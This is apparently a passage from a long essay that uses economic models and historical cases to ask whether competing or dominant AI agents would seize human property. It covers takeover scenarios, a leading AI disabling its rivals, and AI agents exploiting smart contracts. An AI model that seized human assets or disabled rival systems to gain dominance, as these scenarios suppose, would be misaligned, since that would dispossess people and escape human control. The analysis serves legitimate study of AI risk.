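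Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, analyse the case where the cost of taking an asset is fixed and the asset's value rises, which may fit land better. Suppose a field yields 1 a year, the yield grows by 3 per cent a year, interest is 5 per cent and seizing the field costs 100. By their formulas, a lone agent would wait about 54 years, until the annual yield matched the annual interest on the cost. Rivals would take the field after about 23 years, as soon as the present value of its future yields reached 100.

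The race is less wasteful if the agents have different costs. In the example with falling costs, suppose one agent could seize the holdings at half its rival's cost. It only has to act just before year 1, when the rival would break even, so it pays about 50 for holdings worth 100. The owners still lose their property at about year 1, because the date depends on the agent with the second-lowest costs. Lueck and Miceli expect cost advantages to shrink as competitors learn to imitate the leader, and AI agents might be able to copy one another's software much faster than people can copy a skill.

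Lueck and Miceli also report that if competitors know each other's costs, those with higher costs may stay out because they know they would lose. The agent with the lowest costs could then wait the full 4.9 years, provided it could always react in time if a rival decided to enter.

Lueck (1995) found in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* that the law tends to limit races by assigning possession when the claimants differ most. Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, describes Barzel's remedy for inventions, which was to grant or auction exclusive claims. AI agents could grant or auction exclusive claims to human property in the same way. An agent with the sole right to seize the property would not need to hurry, so humans would keep it for almost four more years.

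Economists disagree about how wasteful real races have been. Lueck and Miceli list *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) among the critiques of American homesteading, which gave land to settlers who claimed it. Other economists thought homesteading wasted little. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* argues that even a rush for water rights need not waste their value if the authorities recognise individual claims. This dispute matters more to the racers than to anyone they displace. Haddock points out that the American interior was legally unowned only because the law did not recognise American Indians as its owners.

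Humans would still own their property, so agents would race for it only once they were willing to ignore human titles. The winner would also need the other agents to respect its new title. The property would be worth much less than 100 to the winner if another agent could take it just as easily. A race is therefore most likely where agents respect one another's property but not that of humans.

### How suspicion could start a race

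Fear of precedent could prevent a race, but only while the agents trust one another to hold back. Suppose any seizure makes every agent lose security worth 120, no matter who carries it out. An agent that acts first gains 100 and spends 10. If the others are certain to leave humans alone, a seizure would leave it 30 worse off, so it does nothing. But if another agent is certain to act, an agent that waits loses 120, while one that acts first loses only 30.

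In this example, an agent does better to act if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that somebody else will. The threshold falls as seizure becomes cheaper, from 50 per cent if it costs 40 to 17 per cent if it costs nothing.

More agents make it harder to stay below the threshold. If each rival has an independent 5 per cent chance of acting, an agent with one rival faces a 5 per cent risk of being beaten and can wait, while an agent with six rivals faces a 26 per cent risk and should act. Seven agents could therefore race for property that two would leave alone, even though all seven would prefer that nobody touched it.

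### What the racers spend

Agents can also compete by spending more, for instance on weapons, computing power or lawyers. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled this kind of contest by making each contestant's chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. If an agent spends x and its rivals together spend S, it expects to gain

V × x/(x + S) − x.

The agent stops adding to x when one more unit of spending would raise its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when V × S = (x + S)². With N identical agents, each spends V(N − 1)/N², for a total of V(N − 1)/N.

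Two agents competing to seize holdings worth 100 would spend 25 each, wasting 50 in total. Ten agents would spend 9 each, wasting 90, and the owner loses everything in both cases.

The waste doesn't deter the agents, because each still expects a profit, of 25 with two agents and 1 with ten. If there were a fixed entry cost of 2, only seven agents would join the contest, but one of them would still take everything.

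An owner who could compete on equal terms with the agents would have an even chance of keeping her property against one agent, but only a one-in-eleven chance against ten. Each extra agent therefore makes owners less safe in a contest for exclusive gains, whereas free-riding can make them safer as the number of agents grows.

But the agents would have good reason to avoid the contest. If ten agents divided the holdings peacefully, each would get 10, compared with an expected 1 from the contest. They could also avoid spending on the contest by leaving property with whoever already has it.

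### Respect for whoever got there first

Some animals follow this last rule. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, describes an experiment by Larry Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies. The males occupy hilltops, where they wait for females, and intruders usually retreat after a brief contest. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in a dark room on its days off. After a couple of weeks, each was chasing away every intruder. When he released both on the same day, they fought for many minutes and seriously injured each other. Gilbert never published the study, because a virus wiped out his butterflies before he finished it. *Original Assignment of Private Property* notes that people follow a similar rule for parking spaces and restaurant seats.

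Yee explains the rule with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two rivals compete for a prize worth V. Hawks always fight, and doves always retreat from a hawk. A third type, which biologists call "bourgeois" and Yee calls a possessor, fights for what it holds and retreats when it is the intruder. Each side in a fight has an even chance of winning and an expected harm of h.

An intruder that fights a possessor can therefore expect V/2 − h. If the prize is worth 100 and h is 60, the intruder loses 10 on average and would do better to leave. If h is 40, it gains 10, so hawks do better than possessors and the convention collapses. Respect for possession can last only if h is more than half the value of the prize, so that the total harm to both sides from a fight exceeds what the prize is worth.

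This condition is a serious problem for human owners who can't fight back. If a human owner would win only one fight in ten, an intruder could expect to take 90, so only an expected cost above 90 would deter it. AI agents that could badly hurt one another might respect possession among themselves but ignore it when the possessor was human. Yee notes that the law can raise h by penalising aggressors. If AI agents were willing to impose such penalties on behalf of humans, even an owner who couldn't hurt an intruder could be safe.

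Yee adds trade to the game by letting the two sides value the prize differently. Suppose it is worth 100 to one side and 60 to the other, and each side is equally likely to own it. With his payoffs, either fighting or trading can last if a fight harms each side by between 20 and 40, and whichever habit takes hold first will persist. Agents that started out buying land from humans might therefore go on buying it even once seizing it would do them fairly little harm. But if fighting humans did them almost no harm, the habit of trading wouldn't last.

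The opposite convention, in which the holder always gives way, can also persist in the game. Yee gives the example of *Oecibus civitas*, a social spider. When a spider loses its web, it may enter a neighbour's. The neighbour then leaves and enters another spider's. Yee thinks such conventions are rare because constant moving is wasteful. A rule that humans always gave way to AI agents would avoid most of that waste, since each human holding would have to change hands only once.

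Larger groups can encourage restraint. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) models a group that meets over one resource. If any hawks are present, the doves leave and the hawks fight. Doves can survive only if the harm from injury is greater than the value of the resource divided by N − 1, where N is the size of the group. For a resource worth 100, this threshold is 100 in a group of two but only 10 in a group of eleven, because a hawk in a larger group will probably meet more hawks. But one hawk is enough to take the resource, so a human owner could lose it even if the other ten agents held back.

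Chen and colleagues also study doves that band together, as buffaloes do against predators. The doves can drive out the hawks if they make up a large enough share of the group. When a small share is enough and driving out hawks takes little effort, the hawks disappear. When it takes more effort, the outcome can depend on how many doves there were at the start. AI agents might likewise be able to keep thieves out if enough of them began by defending existing titles. But the doves in the model protect a resource they share among themselves. Human owners would benefit only if the agents defended human titles as well as their own.

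### Rivals that divide the territory

Criminal gangs can't ask a court to enforce their claims, yet some divide territory peacefully. In *Criminal Property Rights Suppress Violence in Urban Drug Markets*, Campana, Giovannetti and colleagues (2025) studied 134 organised crime groups in Merseyside, the English county around Liverpool, using police records from January 2015 to April 2018. They divided the county into 180 areas of about 8,000 people each and used recorded drug crime as a measure of each area's revenue. They measured a group's control of an area by how long it committed all the recorded gang crime there before a member of another group appeared in the records.

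Areas with mid-range revenue stayed under a single group's control the longest and had little violence. The richest areas attracted more groups and more violence, and they changed hands more often.

Campana and colleagues explain this with a model of three groups and three areas. Suppose the areas are worth 100, 60 and 30, and a group that finds an area occupied gains nothing and loses 10. By the model's formulas, each group keeps to its own area if the groups are active more than 87.5 per cent of the time. If they are active between 80 and 87.5 per cent of the time, one group holds the middle area undisturbed while the other two sometimes clash over the richest. If they are active less than 80 per cent of the time, no area is secure, because each group has a good chance of finding the best one empty.

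AI agents that worked around the clock might therefore divide human property with little fighting. But very valuable assets would be harder to divide. If the richest area were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the groups would have to be active about 99 per cent of the time before they stopped competing for it.

The Merseyside findings are descriptive, as Campana and colleagues stress, so they don't show that control by one group causes the peace. Police records also depend on where the police look, so an area can seem firmly controlled because the police caught few people there. Even if the gangs did keep the peace, they kept it among themselves, which doesn't mean they respected residents. If AI agents divided human land in the same way, each owner would still face theft, but by one agent instead of several.

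### What programs do with exposed money

Public blockchains offer more direct evidence about automated programs. A blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone can read, and programs can hold and move money on it without a person's approval. Anyone with an account's secret key can spend the money in it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how programs profit from the order of transactions, notes that pending transactions are also public, which gives everyone a chance to exploit them. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) describes bots bidding against one another to have their transactions go first on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020) describes a failed attempt to rescue exposed funds before a bot could take them.

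More recent measurements show how thoroughly programs search for exposed accounts. *Who Swept My ETH?* (2026) examined programs that redirect money arriving in other people's accounts. It found that attackers had linked 97 per cent of the accounts it checked with leaked keys (4,081 of 4,189) to malicious programs. Across Ethereum, 607,694 accounts were linked to such programs, though many may have lost nothing.

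One account's key was public, so anyone could take control of it. Over ten months, control was reassigned 98,559 times, or about once every four and a half minutes, and 98 per cent of these changes gave it to a program of this kind. The programs took control regardless of who already held the account, as the Hawk-Dove game predicts when displacing a rival costs almost nothing. This also fits Lueck and Miceli's distinction between owning an asset and capturing what flows from it. Nobody could secure the account itself, so the attackers kept competing for each new deposit.

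The same account had a reputation as a trap for people who tried to take money from it. Traps could protect human owners by making thieves less sure that an unguarded asset is safe to take. But this one evidently didn't discourage enough thieves to end the competition.

Competition among bots can also waste much effort. *To Wait or To Probe* (2026) tracked bots that look for price differences between exchanges, which is ordinary trading and not theft. After a change to the network, the number of active bots of one type fell from 782 to 157, but their wasted transactions rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million. Tullock's formula also predicts almost no change in total spending, because 157 equal rivals would together still spend more than 99 per cent of the prize's value. But the formula may not explain the result, since the prize and the cost of each attempt could have changed too.

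These bots mostly follow fixed strategies, whereas AI agents can look for new weaknesses. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Ten models together succeeded against 207 of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, taking a simulated $550 million. Some of the real attacks might have been in the models' training data. Three of the models succeeded in 19, or about 56 per cent, of the cases where the real attack came after their training data ended, taking up to a simulated $4.6 million. Two of the contracts accounted for 92 per cent of that amount.

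Xiao and colleagues also had two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5, the cheaper model, cost an average of $1.22 per contract and $3,476 for the whole search, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw. An agent could therefore make a small profit by checking thousands of small targets, even though almost none had a flaw it could use. This weakens the hope that human holdings would be too small to attract attention.

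The cost of such attacks was also falling much faster than in the example where it halves every year. Xiao and colleagues estimated that the same computing budget bought about 3.4 times as many successful attacks as it had six months earlier, so the cost per successful attack halved roughly every three and a half months. If the cost of seizing human holdings again started at 200 but fell that fast, a lone agent would wait about 1.9 years and rivals would act after three and a half months. The models in this study date from 2025, so the results probably understate what AI agents can do now.

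The real outcomes for the two flawed contracts show how much can depend on who reaches the money first. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging a rescue for one contract, an anonymous stranger recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The researchers couldn't find anyone to warn about the other contract. Four days after their agent discovered the flaw, an attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

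Well-meaning AI agents could rescue human property in the same way, but they would have to win the race every time. If one agent in ten was a rescuer and all ten were equally fast, the rescuer would get there first only one time in ten. Rescuers also have less money for equipment, because a thief can spend what it takes and a rescuer that returns everything can't.

### How different is an economy with courts?

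Blockchain markets lack much of what protects property elsewhere. Thieves are often anonymous, so their victims can't retaliate and other people don't know whom to avoid. A completed transfer is usually final, whereas in an ordinary economy a bank can freeze a payment, a land registry can correct an entry and a court can order a thief to return stolen property. The bots' behaviour is therefore good evidence of what happens to exposed assets when theft carries almost no penalty, but much weaker evidence of how AI agents with reputations and property to lose would behave.

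On a blockchain, code can protect money without any help from the police. The models found usable flaws in only two of the 2,849 contracts, so most of the money was safe from these particular attackers. But promised protection can fail. Some bots profit by trading just ahead of other users, who then get a worse price. The operators of Tron, another blockchain, say their system blocks around 98 per cent of such attempts, but *No Place to Hide* (2026) identified twelve bots that succeeded 38,567 times, with success rates between 74 and 96 per cent.

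Courts could delay a race or prevent it. In the example where the cost halves every year, rivals act after one year. If a court reversed 80 per cent of seizures, an agent could expect to gain only 20 from trying to take the holdings, and rivals would wait about 3.3 years for the cost to fall that far. If it reversed 99 per cent, they would wait about 7.6 years. Reversals alone would only postpone the seizure, because the cost keeps falling. But if the court reversed 80 per cent of seizures and fined the thief 100 each time, an agent would expect to lose 60 even when the seizure itself cost nothing, so none would try.

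This protection requires a court that accepts claims from humans.

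## Would one dominant AI take more than many competing ones?

Agents race for unguarded property because they have rivals. A dominant agent would have no rivals, so it could act slowly, but nobody could stop it from taking everything. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, tentatively concludes that people are safer with many powerful AIs than with one. Older work on bandits and bribes gives a reason to doubt this, because people often keep more when they face one robber than when they face several.

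### How many friendly AIs would it take?

Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the large population because the aligned AIs would advocate for humans. They add that humans could have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do, although in the coalition models described earlier, only members with some coercive power have influence.

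How much these advocates help depends on how many it takes to protect people. With ten AIs, each independently having a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance of at least one advocate is 65 per cent. The chance of at least two is 26 per cent, and of at least three only 7 per cent. Ten AIs are therefore more likely than one to protect people if two advocates are enough, but less likely if it takes three. With a hundred such AIs, the chance of at least five advocates is 98 per cent, and of at least twenty only 0.2 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say humans would need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but don't estimate its size.

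The chances may not be independent either. If developers train all ten AIs in similar ways, one mistake could leave all ten misaligned, and ten would be little better than one. The winner of a contest between AIs may also be less likely than average to be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment may make an AI somewhat less capable, and a less capable AI is less likely to win.

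Assadi also thinks many agents are safer, because a lone agent would have no other owners to alarm by seizing human property. He told AXRP that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery might be 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. Much of the 5 to 10 per cent came from the possibility that one AI would get far ahead of everyone else.

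### Roving and stationary bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) makes the best-known case for preferring a single thief to many. It describes China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

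A roving bandit takes whatever it can find, because the next bandit will take anything it leaves behind. A stationary bandit stays in one place and keeps other thieves out. It earns more by taking only part of each harvest, since people who keep the rest have a reason to plant again. If it collects a third of all income, it also profits from spending another dollar on public order whenever this raises total income by more than three dollars.

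Even a stationary bandit takes as much as it profitably can, and its restraint depends on how long it expects to rule. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to want their king to live long. A dominant AI might show more restraint because it wouldn't age or need an heir. But, as with an absolute monarch, no court could hold it to a promise to respect property.

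The argument also depends on the bandit wanting revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao weren't profit-maximisers. Olson himself says satisfying the Soviet dictators took a large share of the country's output. If a dominant AI wanted the land under people's houses for its own project, lost tax revenue might not matter to it.

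### What happens when several takers share a victim

Several thieves can do more damage than one even if they all stay in one place. Shleifer and Vishny argued in *Corruption* (1993) that bribery reaches extreme levels under weak governments that don't control their agencies. Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, notes for an MIT course, illustrates their model with a builder who needs permits from several officials. An official who raises his price deters some builders. This costs the other officials money too, but he has no reason to care about their loss.

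Suppose a producer makes 1 unit of output if nobody takes any of it, and 1 − t units if a total share t is taken. A single taker collects t × (1 − t), which is highest when t is 0.5. Output is then 0.5, and the taker and the producer get 0.25 each.

Now suppose there are N takers who set their levies independently. One that charges x while the others charge a total of S collects x × (1 − S − x). This is highest when x equals 1 − S − x, which is the same as 1 − t. All N takers make the same calculation, so

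t = N × (1 − t), or t = N/(N + 1).

Four takers therefore charge 0.2 each, and the total levy is 0.8.

| Number of takers | Total levy | Output | Takers' combined income | Producer keeps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The producer keeps about six times as much with one taker as with four. The four takers together also collect less than one would alone, so everyone would gain if they agreed on a total levy of 50 per cent.

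Truck drivers in Indonesia faced a similar problem. *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) used records from 304 trips on which observers, dressed as drivers' assistants, noted more than 6,000 illegal payments. Drivers passed about 20 checkpoints per trip and usually paid police or soldiers about a dollar or less at each. Illegal payments made up about 13 per cent of the cost of a trip, more than the driver's pay.

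A peace agreement then led the government to withdraw troops and police from Aceh province, which reduced the number of checkpoints there. Officers further along the road, in North Sumatra, raised their prices. For each 1 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints on the route, the average bribe in North Sumatra rose by 0.54 to 0.81 per cent. If the officers had been setting prices jointly, it would have risen by 1 per cent and the drivers would have saved nothing. At the measured rates, halving the number of checkpoints would reduce a driver's total payments by 12 to 27 per cent. These results suggest that officers set prices independently, but several of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out joint pricing.

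More takers can also help the victim if the victim needs to deal with only one of them. If any of several officials could issue the same permit, they would undercut one another, and the bribe could fall to zero. Olken describes how this competition helped loggers in Indonesia, where district heads could allow illegal logging in return for bribes. The number of districts almost doubled between 2000 and 2008. Each extra district in a province raised deforestation by about 4 per cent at first and about 8 per cent after three years, and wood prices fell.

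Human savers who could move their money freely between AI-run banks might gain from competition, as the loggers did. Landowners, who can't move their land, would be more like the truck drivers if ten agents could each charge them for keeping it. If the agents competed to sell one another access to human land, having more agents would probably lead to more taking, as it did in the forests.

### Why restraint may not extend to idle owners

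In the worked example, a single taker stops at half because taking more would reduce output so much that it would collect less overall. But a field owned by an idle human yields the same amount whoever owns it. If output stays at 1 whatever the levy, a single taker does best by taking everything, and four competing takers would also take everything between them.

A weak response from the owner doesn't change this. Suppose output is 1 − 0.5t, so a levy of 100 per cent would only halve it. A single taker would collect 0.48 at a levy of 80 per cent and 0.5 at 100 per cent, so it would still take everything. When output falls linearly with the levy, as it does here, a single taker leaves something behind only if taking everything would reduce output by more than half.

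A long horizon doesn't protect idle owners either. Suppose a field yields 5 a year without any work from its owner. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the field is worth 100. Taking half the yield forever is worth 50, so a patient thief would rather have the field. Now suppose the owner's work raises the yield to 15, and she would stop working if she lost the field. Half the yield would then be worth 150, so the thief would do better to leave her in place.

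Patience could even make an agent more likely to seize human property. In the illustration at the start, human capital grew by 3 per cent a year and AI capital by 30 per cent. An agent that left 100 units in human hands for a year, instead of taking and investing them itself, would give up 27 units of growth. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but a rancher has much less reason to do this if the cattle will never be worth anything to him.

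Idle owners might still be able to hide or destroy their property. If a total levy of t carries a probability t that the owners will destroy everything, the takers can expect t × (1 − t), as in the first example. One taker would again choose 50 per cent, and four would reach 80 per cent. The case for preferring a single taker could therefore apply to idle owners, but only if they can still do serious damage. A dominant agent would probably be better at preventing such damage than several agents that were also guarding against one another.

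### Taking part of the property

The agents may be more likely to take some human property than all of it. Assadi told AXRP that total expropriation is rare even after a conquest. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because people already accepted its authority, which made Mexico easier to run. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax their crops instead. But both conquerors spared people who were useful to them. Idle humans in an AI economy might have no such authority and produce nothing to tax.

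Assadi's account of United States policy towards American Indians is closer to the case of idle owners, because the government wanted their land and not their work. Thomas Jefferson expected tribes that took up modern farming to need perhaps a tenth of their land. The government would take the rest in what Assadi called a semi-coerced sale, paying in ploughs and training. Assadi thought this was economically rational, though he didn't claim it was just. Owners could therefore lose 90 per cent of their land even in a partial taking.

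The plan also failed to protect the remaining tenth. The Cherokees adopted modern farming, but white settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government abandoned its agreements with them. Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake, because tribes further west then had little reason to trust American promises. A dominant AI might keep such a bargain more reliably if all its copies shared its goals, since it would have no equivalent of the settlers to control, while ten competing agents would have to stop one another from seizing the protected property.

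AI agents could also take part of humans' property without a war or a forced sale. Suppose humans own 100 of a company's 1,000 shares, and the AI managers change the rules and issue themselves another 1,000 for nothing. The humans still have 100 shares, but their stake has fallen from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The agents could also impose a tax on idle wealth or a compulsory fee for keeping ownership records. If a holding wasn't growing, a fee of 2 per cent a year would consume half of it in about 34 years. If ten agents each charged that fee, it would take about three and a half years.

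These methods take little effort because the agents would use existing tax offices and share registers. They may also provoke less resistance than total seizure, since human owners would still have something to lose by fighting back. Other AI owners would have less reason to oppose a fee charged only to humans than one they also had to pay.

Assadi thought a war in which humans lost part of their property was much more likely if people denied AIs property of their own. The war might then end in "some kind of rectification of property", which would leave humans with some property but less than they were entitled to.

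### One large risk or many small ones

With a dominant agent, almost everything depends on its goals. With many agents, it depends on whether any of them defects and whether the others respond. Suppose each agent has a probability g of choosing to leave human property alone, and the others have a probability r of stopping or reversing a seizure if one occurs. A dominant agent leaves human owners safe with probability g. If the agents' choices are independent, N agents leave them safe with probability

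g^N + (1 − g^N) × r.

If g, the chance that an agent does not defect, is 90 per cent, the chance that none of ten agents defects is only 35 per cent. The others would have to respond successfully to defection about 85 per cent of the time to keep human owners as safe as they would be with one agent. If g is 10 per cent, at least one of the ten is almost certain to defect, but humans are still safer with ten agents if the response works more than 10 per cent of the time. Competition therefore helps most when a single AI would probably be hostile, and is most dangerous when it would probably have left people alone.

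But r may also be low when g is low. If nine in ten agents would rob humans, few would defend them out of concern for their welfare, and the rest would need a selfish reason to respond.

Competition also creates recurring risks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humans could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They acknowledge that if such conflict were likely enough, people might be safer gambling once on the goals of a single AI.

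Suppose competing agents have a 2 per cent chance each year of starting a war that destroys human holdings. The holdings would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, and their chance of surviving would fall below 10 per cent after about 114 years. Over longer periods, a single agent with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned would be safer. This comparison assumes that the single agent's goals never change. If it became hostile after upgrading itself, no rival could stop it.

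### When many agents become one

A world with many agents may not last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI that tries to disable its rival before the rival can protect itself. The leader succeeds if it can prepare its attack in less time than the rival takes to start and finish preparing a defence. Suppose the attack takes 100 days to prepare, the defence takes 50, and the rival starts 51 days after the leader. The attack succeeds because the defence isn't ready until day 101. If a shortage of resources made both preparations take 50% longer, the defence would be ready on day 126 and the attack on day 150, so both AIs would survive.

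The leader has a large advantage if its rivals are months behind and an attack takes only days. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative probabilities for this case, the leader can disable its rival at least 92 per cent of the time. Attackers may also have an advantage early on because they need to find only one weakness. If the attacker and the defender have each found one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different ones, so the defender's fix would not stop the attack.

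More rivals make it harder for one agent to become dominant, because the leader has to defeat all of them and its lead over the next best AI is likely to be smaller. If the leader had an 80 per cent chance against each of ten rivals and the outcomes were independent, its chance of defeating all ten would be 11 per cent. But if all ten ran the same software, one flaw might expose them all, and the leader's chance could be close to 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see a benefit in AIs having different vulnerabilities. They concede that encouraging more AI projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems.

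If one agent became dominant, human owners would lose every protection that depends on rivalry, perhaps within days. An agreed limit on fees or taxes would last only as long as that agent chose to respect it.

The agents could also divide the world between them, with none dominant everywhere. Olson notes that when no leader can overpower the others, each may become the autocrat of a small territory. Each human landowner would then face one local agent able to seize their property. Rival groups are more likely to share power when they are mixed across the same territory. Olson thinks this helps explain why England gained a stronger Parliament, an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights after the civil wars and the overthrow of the Stuarts, when no faction could defeat all the others. AI agents with factories and data centres scattered across the same countries might likewise prefer shared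 courts, but they might not let humans use those courts.

A merger could have a different result from a victory, because the merged agent would act on a bargain between its members' goals. Suppose one of ten equally powerful agents cares about people. It could agree to merge only if human property is left alone. If human holdings were by then a tiny share of all wealth, the other nine would give up very little by accepting. Human owners could then be safer after a merger than under competition, provided the merged agent couldn't change the terms later. If none of the ten cared about people, none would ask for such a term, and after the merger no rival would remain to defend human owners for its own reasons.

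## What happened to weak owners caught between several strong powers?

Rivalry between strong powers has saved some weak owners and ruined others. Siam kept its independence between the British and French empires, while Poland disappeared because three neighbours agreed to divide it. Weak owners generally did best when rivals competed for their help or trade, and worst when rivals agreed how to share what they took.

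Most of these cases concern territory and government, and conquerors often left private landowners in place. The cases are therefore better evidence of how rival powers treat a weak state than of how they treat a weak person's property.

### States that stood between rivals

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after she controlled for power and alliances. Each rival fears that the other will conquer the buffer and gain strength and a strategic advantage. Both might prefer to leave it independent, but neither can credibly promise to do so.

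State death doesn't always involve conquest. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines it as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Fazal reports in a book that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, including Tuscany, which became part of Italy, and Hanover, which became part of Germany. Tuscan farmers usually kept their farms when they came under a new king in 1861.

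Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Lemke, in *How States Die*, counts many more political units as states and also finds that strength is unrelated to state death. These findings are hard to reconcile with the coalition models described earlier, in which survival depends on power. Those models leave out location, and a weak state that no rival wants may be safer than a stronger one on an invasion route.

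Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. In her book, Fazal links this to a norm against conquest that the United States has supported, and warns that conquest could return if American power or preferences changed. According to a note by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Lemke finds that death rates after 1945 fell even more for groups that held territory without international recognition. The norm may not fully explain the decline, because nuclear weapons also appeared in 1945 and nationalism was making occupied peoples harder to rule.

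The norm has also needed an enforcer. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. The United States had its own reasons to act, including the region's oil. AI agents that policed one another would need an enforcer with its own reasons to act.

### Poland and the equal division

Russia, Prussia and Austria took land from Poland, a buffer between them, without fighting one another. Around 1770 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that Russia would become too strong. Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three would take Polish land instead. In 1772 they took nearly a third of Poland's territory.

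Suppose three powers have strengths of 50, 40 and 30, and taking a weak neighbour would add 24. If the strongest took all of it, it would have 74 and could overpower the other two, which have 70 between them, so those two have good reason to stop it. But if each of the three takes 8, they end up with 58, 48 and 38. The gaps between them stay the same, so none has a reason to defend the neighbour.

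Poland looked for an ally, and in 1790 Prussia promised to help if Poland came under attack. The next year Poland adopted a constitution that would have strengthened its government. Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 both countries took more Polish land. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest in 1795, and Poland did not regain full independence until 1918. Poland's reforms gave Russia a reason to attack before they took effect. Human owners could face the same danger if they tried to rebuild their coercive power while AI agents were still able to stop them.

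Polish landowners fared better than the Polish state. Most nobles kept their estates, although Prussia took over crown and church lands and Russia confiscated the property of nobles who joined uprisings. The new rulers needed nobles to help govern the countryside and peasants to farm it.

### Africa and the rule of effective occupation

European governments competed for territory in Africa under rules they had agreed on among themselves. Fourteen governments attended the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, but no African ruler did. The conference required any power claiming new territory on the African coast to notify the others and to maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights. This rule, known as effective occupation, formally covered only the coasts, but governments used similar arguments about land further inland. A power that waited to claim land risked losing it to a rival.

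The rule can't have caused the race, which had already begun with France taking Tunisia in 1881 and Britain occupying Egypt in 1882, but it probably rewarded haste. Europeans controlled roughly a tenth of Africa in 1870 and nine-tenths by 1914. They rarely fought one another over it. When British and French forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, France withdrew, and in 1904 France accepted Britain's position in Egypt in return for freedom to act in most of Morocco.

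Ethiopia was one of the few African states to remain independent. Emperor Menelik II obtained rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Rivalry among the Europeans made it easier for him to buy weapons, but he also had a large army to use them.

Colonial rule affected African landowners unevenly. The Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, claimed all land it considered vacant, including forests that people used but didn't live in. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, chiefs and lawyers persuaded the British government to drop a bill that would have given the colony control over much of the land. The Gold Coast had few European settlers and depended heavily on what Africans grew and sold. Seizing land was more attractive in places such as Kenya, where settlers wanted it.

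### Why Siam survived

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims to the land east of the Mekong. British merchants handled much of Siam's foreign trade, but Britain didn't defend Siam. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into the central Chao Phraya valley without the other's consent.

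The two rivals' promise partly solved the commitment problem that Fazal describes, but it covered only the middle of the country. Siam gave up more territory to France in 1904 and 1907, and ceded four Malay states to Britain in 1909. According to popular accounts, it lost almost half its land. The historian Thongchai Winichakul argued in *Siam Mapped* (1994) that rulers in many of the lost areas paid tribute to more than one overlord, and that Siam was itself competing to absorb those areas.

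AI agents might likewise guarantee a core of human property and divide the rest. But Siam helped to save itself by reorganising its army and administration, and it had rice to sell. It is also a single case, and Fazal found that buffer states usually faced a higher risk.

### When weak nations had only one power to deal with

Several American Indian nations did well for a time by dealing with more than one empire. Until Britain conquered New France in 1760, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, could bargain with both the British and the French, who each wanted their trade and military help. Historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes a similar arrangement around the Great Lakes. That arrangement ended after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped backing its Indian allies against the United States. Spain agreed to give up Florida in 1819, which left the nations east of the Mississippi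 with no power other than the United States to turn to.

The European powers also had a rule for dividing the continent among themselves. Under the discovery rule, the government whose subjects discovered a territory had a better claim to it than any other European government (Kades, *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, 2000). The rule didn't settle what rights the inhabitants had. European governments often ignored it when it didn't suit them, but Kades thinks it prevented at least some conflicts.

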